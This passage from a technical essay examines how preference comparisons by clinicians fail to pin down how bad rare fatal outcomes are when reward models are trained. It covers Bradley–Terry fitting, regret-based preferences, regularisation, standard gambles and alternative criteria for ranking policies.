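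Hospitals review deaths much more often than uneventful recoveries, so their samples are rarely random. Researchers studying rare deaths also have good reason to oversample them. If half the pairs include a fatal bleed, A's share drops to 46.5% and the model ranks B slightly higher. Reweighting the pairs to match their true frequencies corrects the average, but the few deaths then have very little influence.

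Good endings can distort the model more than bad ones. Suppose instead that A really is the worse regime, and clinicians who can't see the endings favour it in only 27% of pairs. If seeing an uneventful recovery raises that share to 40%, seeing a death lowers it to 10%, and 99 of every 100 patients under A do well, then A's overall share is 39.7%. B's lead in log-odds shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4. More data won't help, since additional patients will have the same mix of endings.

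These calculations assume that the reward model isn't given the patient's final outcome, as in the sepsis study by Tan and colleagues, where trajectories stopped 48 hours after diagnosis. A model that is given the outcome can assign death its own penalty, but that penalty partly measures how much physicians blame the treating clinician. In the abdominal pain case, the odds that a physician called the care adequate were about nine times as high after a good outcome as after a bad one. Treated as a difference in Bradley–Terry scores, that is a penalty of 2.2 points. This penalty reflects how harshly physicians judge a colleague, which need not match how bad the outcome was for the patient.

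### Partial return and regret

The usual reward model assumes that raters compare trajectories by their total reward, also known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, which is how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let V\*(s) be the expected total from state s if every decision from then on is the best possible. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total if the doctor chooses treatment a now and makes the best decisions afterwards. Then

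regret(τ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)])).

In the anticoagulant example, let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Prescribing the drug has an expected value of 0.98, and withholding it has an expected value of 0.95. Prescribing has zero regret, even for a patient who bleeds to death, and withholding has a regret of 0.03, even for a patient who survives. If a treated patient dies and an untreated one lives, a rater who judges by regret still tends to prefer the treated course, while a rater who judges by partial return prefers the untreated one.

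Judgments based on regret can also depend on how bad death is. Regime A has an expected value of 0.99 + 0.01u, which exceeds regime B's 0.95 only if u is above −4. A rater who reports regret therefore prefers A's decisions above that threshold and B's below it, while a rater who ranks endings gives the same order in both cases. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always determines which policies are optimal, whereas error-free preferences based on partial return sometimes do not.

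This advantage exists only if the rater can recognise the best decision, and rare outcomes make that difficult. A clinician who has treated 50 patients under regime A has a 60% chance of never having seen a fatal bleed. Clinicians' overall judgments may also be inconsistent with their own predictions. *Appropriateness of Care* describes research in which eight experts rated how appropriate endarterectomy (surgery to clear a narrowed artery) was for 45 types of patient, and estimated the likely outcomes with and without it. The researchers used each expert's estimates to calculate how appropriate the surgery should be. The correlations between these results and the experts' own ratings ranged from −0.38 to 0.45, and only two were significantly positive.

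People may also exaggerate small risks. Suppose a clinician's true value for death, u, is −1, but the clinician treats a 1% risk as if it were 4%. Regime A then seems worth 0.92, so the clinician chooses B. An algorithm that assumes the clinician used the correct risk will conclude that u is below −4. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested this kind of mismatch with simulated raters judging a robot's movements among people. Some raters maximised expected utility, and others distorted risks in the way psychologists have measured. The learned rewards led to better actions when the algorithm assumed the correct type of rater.

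Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if raters report regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the fitted function approximates each decision's regret with the sign reversed. Without estimation error, this still leads to the right policy, because the best decision in every state scores zero and all others score less. But the scores do not measure how patients fared. A patient who dies after the correct treatment gets the same top score as one who recovers, so a hospital that used these scores to look for a regime's worst results would miss that death.

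### Training raters to follow one model

In the 2022 study, regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did. The raters were online workers judging a delivery vehicle's routes in a simple game with no random events, so a good decision could never have an unlucky result.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), used the same kind of game to test whether researchers could steer raters towards one preference model. When the screen displayed each route's partial return or regret, raters followed the displayed quantity more closely. This is only a proof of concept, since displaying these numbers requires knowing the reward in advance.

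Training the raters was more practical. The researchers taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret, and compared them with ten untrained people. Both trained groups followed their assigned model significantly more closely. Training in regret also produced better reward functions, while training in partial return produced worse ones. In a second experiment, participants learned the method in one game and rated routes in another. The partial-return training carried over to the new game but the regret training did not, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Even so, the regret model fitted untrained raters better than the partial-return model fitted raters trained to use it.

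Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move them towards regret.

The experiment most relevant to rare bleeds is the one that added chance, using tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither of the questions it tested moved answers significantly towards its intended model. The researchers meant "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it moved people towards the regret model instead. With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects, but it gives little reason to expect that rewording a question will make clinicians ignore a death.

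### Hiding the outcome

AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends hiding the patient's outcome from reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes, so that the outcome can't bias their judgment. The Dutch experiment shows that physicians can judge care without knowing the outcome, because one group did so.

When outcomes are hidden, raters lose the information that terminal feedback is supposed to provide. They can't compare a fatal bleed with two more days in hospital if they see neither. If courses under regime A look identical until the bleed, raters will judge them all alike, based on whatever they already believe about the risk.

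Baron and Hershey also explain why outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. A doctor may have known things that the reviewer doesn't. For example, a patient who fell out of bed may have been visibly confused beforehand, even if nobody wrote that down. Outcomes also show how risky a treatment is when a reviewer sees many similar cases. Researchers can estimate this risk from the records and tell the raters, but they can't do the same for facts that nobody recorded.

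Outcomes are harder to hide from raters when care has several decision points, because each decision's result becomes part of the history for the next. A rater who reads about an emergency transfusion on day 3 can guess what happened after the dose on day 2. Results stay hidden only if the rater judges each decision using just the record up to that point, which requires many more judgments per patient.

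It may be better to have clinicians first judge the decisions with the ending hidden and the risks stated, then see the ending and judge how the course went. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a similar combination but did not test it. In their lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying a ticket is unwise.

### How much clinicians disagree

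Clinicians still disagree when they don't know how a case ended. In the Dutch trauma case, 31% of the physicians who didn't know the outcome called the care adequate and 69% did not. Two physicians picked at random from that group would agree about 57% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if they had answered at random. For the abdominal pain case, the figure is 73%.

The same physicians made treatment decisions for another patient with abdominal pain. About 95% would prescribe some pain relief and 84% would order an ultrasound, but only 46% would prescribe an opioid. The patient's sex and medical history varied between versions of the case, which explains some of the disagreement. But physicians who read about a patient with no history of a functional disorder, such as fibromyalgia, were still divided, with 53% choosing an opioid.

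Tan and colleagues found much closer agreement when three clinicians graded sepsis summaries, but the clinicians used a shared scale on which the outcome largely determined the grade. Clinicians can agree about how a patient ended up without agreeing about the treatment decisions. A standard definition of sepsis also may not match what clinicians would do. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases and found that, on average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under a widely used definition.

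### When a minority cares most about the severe outcome

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons treats disagreement as random error. Suppose 80% of clinicians value a fatal bleed at −1 and 20% value it at −20, while all value going home on day 5 at 1 and on day 7 at 0.95. The average value of a fatal bleed is then −4.8, which makes regime A worth 0.942 on average, slightly less than regime B.

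A pooled Bradley–Terry model gives a different result. Clinicians in the majority choose going home on day 7 over death about 87.5% of the time, and those in the minority do so virtually every time. The pooled rate is about 90%, which implies a gap of 2.2 points between the two outcomes and a value for death of −1.25. Regime A then appears to be worth about 0.98 and comes out well ahead. The minority's much stronger preference hardly affects the pooled rate because no clinician can choose the better course more than 100% of the time.

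Comparing decisions instead of endings doesn't solve this. Four-fifths of the clinicians would prefer A's decisions and one-fifth B's, so A would win again. The comparisons measure how many clinicians hold each view, but mostly not how strongly they hold it.

This doesn't prove that the minority should prevail. Averaging values assumes that two days in hospital mean the same to everyone, and some of the minority may be influenced by having recently seen a patient bleed to death. But a hospital should at least know that its clinicians disagree, which a single fitted reward hides.

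### Giving patients' preferences a role

Patients and clinicians can disagree too, as they did when they ranked outcomes of pneumonia. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cholesterol drugs in which both groups weighed six features. Patients ranked how they took the drug and how often they took it second and third, after avoiding liver damage, but providers ranked those two features last.

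PiPrO is a method for combining the two viewpoints in one prediction. A small neural network produces one score from a description of the case written for the community and another from a description written for physicians. The final prediction mixes them:

score = α · community score + (1 − α) · physician score

The algorithm learns α, a number between 0 and 1, by rewarding predictions that match the labels from each group. In a simulation with 10,000 artificial cases, the task was to predict an outcome such as whether a patient took their medication. Community labels covered every case, but some were flipped at random. Physician labels covered only some cases and were skewed towards the patient taking the medication.

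As intended, α moved towards physicians when the community labels became noisier and towards the community when the physician labels became more biased. Predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the learned α often moved close to 0 or 1 when only one group's labels were unreliable. Rewarding agreement with the labels therefore made the predictions less accurate.

The simulation also leaves out the hardest kind of conflict, in which two people disagree without either being mistaken. Both sets of labels are imperfect copies of one true outcome, so the groups differ only because they make mistakes. But a patient may simply fear a bleed more than their doctor does, and then no true label exists that could determine α.

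Other methods estimate a separate set of priorities for each patient. Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, argue that comparing trajectories can't do this because each patient experiences only one. Clinicians can compare the trajectories of different patients, but the resulting reward reflects the clinicians' priorities and is the same for every patient.

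Latent-utility Q-learning gives each patient a set of unobserved weights E, which add up to 1, on a list of outcomes Y. The patient's utility is the weighted sum of the outcomes. Questionnaires and satisfaction ratings collected during care provide evidence about the weights. The method estimates the weights and the effects of treatment separately, then multiplies them:

E[utility | history, treatment] = E[weights | history] · E[outcomes | history, treatment]

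Suppose one treatment for back pain is expected to score 6 for physical function and 3 for pain relief, and another is expected to score 4 and 7. A patient who puts 70% of the weight on function and 30% on pain relief should get the first treatment, because its weighted score is 5.1 against 4.9. If those weights are reversed, the patient should get the second, which then scores 6.1 against 3.9. The same comparison can be extended to a whole regime by working backwards from the last decision, as in ordinary Q-learning.

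Separating the two estimates requires the extra assumption that, given the recorded history, including the questionnaire answers, a patient's true priorities have no further connection with the treatment they receive or how they respond to it. This assumption fails if, for example, patients tell their doctor about a fear of bleeding that the questionnaire didn't cover. In simulations based on sequential randomised trials, the method outperformed both earlier preference-based methods and Q-learning with a simple combination of outcomes. It can also use a satisfaction rating from the end of the study, but patients who died can't provide one, and hindsight may affect survivors' ratings as it does clinicians' judgments.

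Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, let priorities change between stages. A student with epilepsy might accept some risk of seizures to keep a clear head, then choose differently after moving somewhere that requires driving. At each stage, a questionnaire provides an estimate of the patient's preference H, and the utility is

U = Φ(H) · F + [1 − Φ(H)] · S,

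where F scores efficacy, S scores toxicity (with higher scores better), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns H into a weight between 0 and 1. With H = 0 the two count equally, and with H = 1 efficacy gets about 84% of the weight. The method then builds a decision tree for each stage, starting with the last, and can choose among more than two treatments. Zhong and Wang tested it only in simulations.

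The questionnaire determines how much toxicity matters to a patient compared with efficacy. But whoever designs the toxicity score S has already decided how much worse a fatal bleed is than nausea, and that weighting is the same for every patient.

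## What comparisons reveal about the severity of rare outcomes

Suppose clinicians judged only how patients fared, never made mistakes and all ranked every pair of courses the same way. This would remove the problems caused by hindsight and disagreement, but the hospital still couldn't tell from the comparisons whether regime A or regime B was better.

Comparisons of finished courses give only ordinal information, meaning which course is better but not by how much. Choosing the regime with the higher expected value requires cardinal information, because the choice depends on how much is lost when a patient dies. Very different values for that loss produce the same ranking of courses, but some favour regime A and others regime B. The better regime is therefore not identifiable from the comparisons. Clinicians with opposite views about the regimes could supply exactly the same data, and collecting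 more of it wouldn't help.

The third premise follows from arithmetic. The second premise holds for averages but not for medians and other quantiles, which need only a ranking, as Manski and Mullahy point out in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2026). Most of the dispute is about the first premise.

### The break-even point

If going home on day 5 is worth 1 and going home on day 7 is worth 0.95, regime B has the higher expected value exactly when u, the value of death, is below −4. Compared with going home on day 5, regime B loses 0.05 for every patient, and regime A loses 1 − u for one patient in a hundred. Regime B is therefore better when 0.01 × (1 − u) is more than 0.05, which means the loss from death is more than 100 times the loss from two extra days in hospital. The rarer death is under regime A, the worse it has to be to change the decision. If regime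 A killed one patient in a thousand, the break-even ratio would be 1,000.

The three endings rank in the same order for every u below 0.95, but regime A is worth 0.999 when u is 0.9, 0.99 when u is 0, and −9.01 when u is −1,000.

Sometimes a ranking of the outcomes is enough to choose between two regimes. A regime under which 99.5% of patients went home on day 5 and 0.5% died would beat regime A for any u below 1. A ranking isn't enough to choose between regimes A and B, because A gets more patients home by day 5 and B gets more home by day 7.

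*The threshold model revisited* describes a real decision with the same structure. An anticoagulant prevents about 81% of recurrent blood clots but carries a 4.8% risk of bleeding. If a clot is 1.3 times as bad as a bleed, patients should take the drug when their risk of another clot is above 4.4%. If a clot is 22 times as bad, the most extreme view the paper cites, the threshold drops to 0.3%. Two people with these views would both rank a clot as worse than a bleed, but only the second would give the drug to a patient with a 2% risk of another clot.

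A cautious hospital might choose the regime that does the least damage if its guess about u is wrong, but which regime that is depends on the scale. On the scale where u is the unknown, the loss from wrongly choosing B is less than 0.05 per patient, while the loss from wrongly choosing A has no limit, so caution favours B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* considers the worst welfare loss over all normalised rewards that fit the comparisons (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). If normalising means setting death to 0 and day 5 to 1, the unknown becomes the value of day 7, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss is then at most 0.01 from wrongly choosing A and up to 0.99 from wrongly choosing B, so the same rule favours A.

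### Two impossibility results

Two papers about language models prove general versions of this argument. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that if a developer has only judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better, no algorithm can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

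In the hospital, the patients who would bleed to death under regime A correspond to one prompt and everyone else to the other. If clinicians could see how each patient would fare under both regimes, they would prefer A in 99 of every 100 comparisons, whatever the value of u. Clinicians can also compare courses across patients, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Those comparisons rank all three endings but still don't measure how much worse one is than another.

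The theorem assumes that preferences between models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, so the developer maximises an average utility. Continuity rules out a clinician who would refuse any risk of death, however small, whatever the benefit. The result also concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still choose correctly for many preferences.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much utility is lost by training on comparisons. In its setting, a language model has m strategies for answering questions, and training decides which strategy to use for each question. The trainer has unlimited, error-free comparisons between every pair of strategies on every question. Even so, for any training algorithm there is some utility function under which the best possible model's utility exceeds the trained model's by a factor that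 grows at least as fast as the square root of m. This holds even if all utilities lie between 0 and 1.

The important assumption is that the model can't recognise each question and choose the best strategy for it. Doctors have a similar limitation. If they knew in advance who would bleed under regime A, they could give those patients regime B and everyone else regime A, and they would need only a ranking. The severity of death matters because doctors have to treat patients alike when they can't tell them apart. We can learn little from the square-root bound about a choice between only two regimes, for which the break-even calculation is more useful.

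### What the frequency of disagreement adds

In their basic form, both results assume error-free comparisons. The main reply is that real raters sometimes choose the worse course, and under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart the two courses are. If k is the raters' consistency, the log-odds of choosing day 5 over day 7 are 0.05k, and the log-odds of choosing day 5 over death are (1 − u)k. Dividing the second by the first removes k and leaves (1 − u)/0.05, the ratio the hospital needs to compare with 100, so u is identifiable if the model is correct.

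This is a good reply in principle. Whether it helps in practice depends on how often raters would make the informative mistakes.

| Gap in Bradley–Terry score | How often raters choose the worse course |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 times in 100 |
| 2 | 12 times in 100 |
| 5 | about once in 150 |
| 10 | about once in 22,000 |
| 50 | about once in 5,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 |

Suppose raters prefer day 5 to day 7 in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. At the break-even point, the gap between day 5 and death is 100 times as large, or 50. If all eight billion people on Earth each compared day 5 with death once every second, it would take about 20,000 years on average for one of them to prefer death.

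Comparisons without a reversal set a lower limit on the gap. If raters prefer survival to death in all 10,000 comparisons, the true reversal rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the gap is at least 8.1. That makes death at least 16 times as bad as two extra days, but this limit is far too low to show whether death is more than 100 times as bad. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the lower limit on the gap by only 2.3.

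For a break-even reversal to occur once in 10,000 comparisons, the gaps would have to be 9.2 for death and 0.092 for two days. Raters would then choose day 5 over day 7 only 52% of the time. The method therefore works for rare deaths only if raters hardly care about the common outcome or can hardly tell its two versions apart.

Even if reversals occur, they may have nothing to do with severity. A rater who clicks the wrong button once in 100 comparisons produces a gap of about 4.6 between day 5 and death, whether u is −1 or −1,000. In the model, these errors make death seem less bad. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar point with two corrections that nearly everyone would prefer, one to a spelling mistake and the other to dangerous medical advice. The preference rates are almost the same, so the model assigns the two corrections equal importance.

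They also report that people's stated valuations of better responses follow a more peaked distribution than the logistic, and take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This is weak evidence, because the model describes noise in judging a single pair, while their distribution pools thousands of different pairs.

The exact form of the noise also matters. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi study raters who choose course i over course j with probability uᵢ/(uᵢ + uⱼ), and prove that learning can still go badly wrong. Multiplying both utilities by 100 leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons within one case can't show that the stakes were higher in that case. Researchers therefore have to know in advance how noise relates to strength of preference, because they can't learn this from comparisons alone.

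### How the fitting procedure sets the value of death

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), Bradley–Terry scores have a unique best fit, up to an added constant, only if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If death never wins a comparison, no such chain starts from death, and the likelihood keeps rising as death's score falls towards minus infinity. A computer fitting the model still returns a number for that score.

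*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that, under an independence condition, an item's fitted score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among preferred courses to its frequency among rejected ones. If an ending appears only in rejected courses, this ratio is zero and the score has no finite value.

Most software avoids infinite scores by regularisation, which penalises large values. Suppose raters choose day 5 over death in all of 1,000 comparisons, and the fitting procedure subtracts λ/2 times the squared gap from the log-likelihood. The best-fitting gap d then satisfies

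1,000 / (1 + exp(d)) = λd.

The gap for death is 3.4 when λ is 10, 5.2 when λ is 1 and 9.3 when λ is 0.01. If the gap for two days in hospital is still about 0.5, death is rated between 7 and 19 times as bad as those two days. Regime A ranks first at all three values of λ, even if the clinicians think death is a million times worse.

Without this kind of regularisation, the conclusion can be the opposite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses direct preference optimisation, a method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. If raters always prefer one response to another, the fitted policy eventually gives the rejected response a probability of zero. The method's penalty for moving away from its starting policy can slow this but can't prevent it. An infinite reward gap for death would make the hospital choose regime B even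 if regime A killed only one patient in a billion. The choice between regimes can therefore depend on a regularisation setting that no clinician has seen.

Health economists had the same problem when they tried to place death on a quality-of-life scale. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) analysed answers from 282 people aged 65 or over about whether 16 described lives were worth living. Only 26% considered any of them worse than death, and 14% volunteered that life is always worth living. For people who hold that view without exception, the model implies an infinite gap between death and the lives described.

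The researchers then resampled the answers to vary the share of people who ever chose death. On a scale where death is 0 and the best life is 1, the estimated value of the worst described life fell from 0.26 when that share was 10% to −0.13 when it was 75%. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how many people would ever choose death, which isn't the same as how bad people think death is. The problem would be worse with regimes A and B, because hardly anyone would prefer death to going home on day 7.

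### Chains of intermediate outcomes

Clinicians could compare each outcome with a slightly worse one instead of comparing day 5 directly with death. The chain might run from a longer stay through transfusion, emergency surgery and disabling stroke to death. If neighbouring outcomes are 2 points apart, clinicians will prefer the worse one 12% of the time, which is often enough to measure easily. Twenty-five such steps cover a gap of 50 points. With 400 comparisons per step, or 10,000 in total, the standard error of the summed gap is about 0.8 points.

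This is much better than direct comparisons, but it assumes that a point means the same thing at every step. Flynn and colleagues explain that choice data can be used to estimate only a difference in utility divided by the amount of noise, and that the noise probably varies along the scale. If judgments were twice as noisy over the more severe half of the chain, the estimated total would be 37.5 instead of 50, and the hospital would choose regime A when the clinicians were exactly at the break-even point. The shape of the noise matters less, since replacing the logistic curve with a normal one changes the estimated ratio from 100 to about 95.

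The last link in the chain is also difficult, because it requires a living outcome that raters sometimes consider worse than death. If clinicians never consider any outcome worse than death, the chain doesn't reach death, and the comparisons again set no upper limit on the gap in severity between death and the other outcomes. *ResponseRank* is designed to learn the strength of preferences as well as their direction, but it also requires connected comparisons.

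### Ratings and willingness to pay

Clinicians could also say how much better one course is than another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method that uses graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" to estimate thresholds on the scale of reward differences. Each answer corresponds to an interval between thresholds, and nobody has to set the spacing beforehand. This is useful for moderate differences, but the top answer covers everything above the last threshold, and every comparison with death would fall there.

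Numerical rating scales also have a maximum. Dechartres, Albaladejo and colleagues (2011), in *Delphi-Consensus Weights for Ischemic and Bleeding Events*, asked French anaesthesiologists and cardiologists to rate the severity of clots and bleeds so that a trial could combine them in one outcome. Of the 32 experts who took part, 25 completed a second round after seeing the group's first answers. They gave a median rating of 3 to a bleed that prolongs the hospital stay and 9 to a brain haemorrhage with severe disability. The steering committee set death at 10 without asking them.

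The experts agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, but their agreement doesn't show that the scale's spacing is right. If the ratings are used as weights, death counts as 3.3 times as bad as a bleed that prolongs the stay. On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, any event rated above 0 counts as at least a tenth as bad as death. An expert would have to rate two extra days at 0.1 to reach the break-even ratio of 100, so a hospital that used such a scale would choose regime A whatever nonzero rating the experts gave those days.

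Weights chosen by experts are value judgments, as *Net Clinical Benefit of Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* stresses in discussing a procedure to prevent strokes. The paper recommends reporting results for a range of plausible weights. For regimes A and B, that range would need to extend well past 100.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with a better one, which took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. In 401 cases, raters also compared two whole models that differed on three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favoured the model raters preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. This is direct evidence that cardinal answers help when good and bad results have to be traded off, although the stakes were only the quality of chatbot answers. The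 method assumes that each extra dollar has the same value, which can't hold for death, because people can't offer more money than they have.

### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, a rater chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that leads either to a better outcome, usually perfect health, or to death. The interviewer varies the risk of death, q, until the rater has no preference. If perfect health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the certain outcome then has a utility of 1 − q.

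For the hospital, the certain outcome is going home on day 7, and the gamble offers day 5 with a risk q of death. At the point of indifference, 0.95 = (1 − q) + qu, so

u = 1 − 0.05/q.

| Highest risk of death the rater accepts to save two days | Implied value of death, u | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | A |
| 2% | −1.5 | A |
| 1% | −4 | Equal |
| 0.5% | −9 | B |
| 0.1% | −49 | B |

At a risk of 1%, the gamble is regime A and the certain outcome is regime B. The rater still only states a preference, but it carries cardinal information because the rater is comparing risks rather than endings. Judgments of regret can reveal whether u is above −4 for the same reason.

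Stating outcomes as risks also solves the problem of raters never reversing their preferences. If the gap between day 5 and death is 50, a 1% risk of death contributes only 0.5, as much as two days in hospital. Near the break-even point, raters would split about evenly, and researchers learn most from their disagreements there. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* describes an experiment based on this principle, in which 152 patients and 164 physicians chose between treatments with different yearly risks of stroke, heart attack, embolism and bleeding. The patients' choices implied that a disabling stroke mattered 2.6 times as much as a major bleed outside the skull, and physicians weighted the outcomes differently.

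A hospital might not need many such questions. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of cardinal questions it uses grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. Only one number is missing for regimes A and B.

### Weaknesses of the gamble

Many gambles use steps that are too coarse for rare outcomes. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) offered 302 British adults risks of death in steps of 10%. A clinician who refused a 10% risk in such a list would show only that u is below 0.5. The software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* used steps of 1% and displayed the risk as blacked-out faces in a grid of 100. Steps of 1% are just fine enough to place a rater above or below the break-even point for regime A, but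 too coarse for a regime that kills one patient in a thousand.

Robinson and colleagues used a chained gamble to value seizures lasting a day, since few people can sensibly weigh one bad day against immediate death. Respondents first valued a severe health state against death, then valued the seizure against that state. The hospital could use a non-fatal bleed that needs surgery as the intermediate state. If a clinician would accept a 10% risk of this bleed to save two days, and a 5% risk of death to avoid the bleed, the implied risk of death for two days is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, so u is −9. Neither question involves a tiny risk, and the calculation needs no model of noise. But errors in the two answers multiply, so if both answers are twice as high as they should be, the true risk is 0.125% and u is −39.

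People also find gambles hard. In Robinson and colleagues' survey, 56% of respondents called the task difficult or a little difficult, although only 3% said they hadn't understood it. In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, 125 of 407 Korean participants gave inconsistent answers to gambles, compared with 84 on a rating scale. These studies didn't test clinicians, who may cope better than the general public.

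A deeper problem is that the formula assumes people maximise expected utility. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured how 97 Dutch students weighed gains, losses and probabilities. The median student gave losses twice the weight of equal gains, and most exaggerated small risks. Both tendencies make people refuse gambles they would otherwise accept. A clinician whose value for death is −1.5 should accept a risk of up to 2% to save two days. If the same clinician gives losses double weight, they will accept a risk of only about 1%, and the formula will put their value for death at −4.

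When Lipman and colleagues corrected for these effects, the average utility of a mild health problem fell from 0.75 to 0.51. The correction brought the gamble's results into line with those of time trade-off, a method in which people give up years of life for better health. But 0.51 seems very low for a mild problem, for which the standard Dutch value is 0.876. It's also debatable whether a strong aversion to losses is an error to remove or part of what a clinician values.

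Some people will accept no risk of death, so q is zero and u is again minus infinity. Others accept risks so small that their answers look alike on the usual scale. Utilities of 0.99 and 0.999 for going home on day 7 are easy to round to the same number, but they correspond to values for death of −4 and −49.

The answer may also depend on who bears the risk. A clinician might accept a 1% risk for themselves but not recommend it to anyone else. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes a planned study in which patients and clinicians will see the same descriptions of strokes and bleeds, and some clinicians will be randomly assigned to answer as if they were advising a patient.

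## Criteria for ranking policies when severe outcomes are rare

If a hospital can't find out how bad its clinicians think death is, it could rank regimes by something other than expected value. Statisticians have developed several criteria, some of which don't require a value for death. These criteria don't all rank regimes A and B in the same order.

| Criterion | When regime B ranks first |
|---|---|
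| Expected value | u is below −4 |
| Probability that a random patient does better | Never |
| Priority ordering | The tolerance for extra deaths is below 1 in 100 |
| 5th percentile of outcomes | Never |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | u is below 0.75 |
| Limit on the death rate | The limit is below 1% |

Only expected value and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes depend on u. Priority ordering and a limit on deaths require someone to choose a threshold instead of u. The probability of winning and the 5th percentile rank regime A higher no matter how bad death is.

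### The probability of winning

Suppose we compare a random patient treated under regime A with a random patient treated under regime B. In 99% of such pairs, A's patient goes home two days earlier, and in the other 1%, A's patient dies. A's patient therefore fares better in 99% of pairs, whether the utility of death, u, is 0 or −1,000,000.

The chemotherapy algorithm of Cheng and colleagues uses this criterion to choose doses. It prefers dose aᵢ to dose aⱼ if

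P(t(aᵢ) ⊐ t(aⱼ)) > P(t(aⱼ) ⊐ t(aᵢ)),

where t(a) is the random trajectory that follows dose a under the current policy, and ⊐ means "is better than". When the algorithm compares two patients, survival comes before everything else. When it compares two doses, it only counts how many pairs each dose wins, so survival has little influence if deaths are rare. In about 90% of the ten-pair samples that the later version used, none of regime A's patients would die. Deaths were common in the chemotherapy simulation, so the problem would not have shown up there.

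The best argument for counting wins is that an average can favour a treatment that leaves most people worse off. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (Parnas, Even and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that costs many low-paid workers a little each month and gives a few highly paid workers a lot. Average income rises although the majority loses. Counting wins also requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it works for outcomes with no common unit, such as death, stroke and hospital admission.

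But switching from regime A to regime B has the same structure as the salary example. Of every 100 patients, 99 lose two days and one gains a great deal. The large gain goes to someone who would otherwise die, not to someone who is already well off, but this doesn't change the number of wins, and regime A would still win if it killed 49% of patients.

Parnas and colleagues apply the criterion to patients with particular characteristics. Let w(y | y′) be 1 if outcome y is better than y′, ½ if they tie and 0 if y is worse. Ideally, researchers would compare each patient's outcome with and without treatment, but even a randomised trial doesn't reveal how often one would beat the other in the same person. The method instead compares a treated patient i with a different, untreated patient j who has the same characteristics x:

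E[w(Yᵢ | Yⱼ) | Xᵢ = Xⱼ = x, i treated, j untreated].

One way to estimate this is to average all k² comparisons between the k treated and k untreated patients most similar to x. The result matches the within-patient comparison if x includes every characteristic that affects which outcome is better. Parnas and colleagues acknowledge that including them all may be impossible, for example when unmeasured genetic factors matter.

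Personalising the criterion helps only patients whose records clearly show a high risk. A patient would get regime B only if their risk of a fatal bleed under regime A was above 50%. Someone with a known risk of 10% would still get regime A.

### The win ratio in clinical trials

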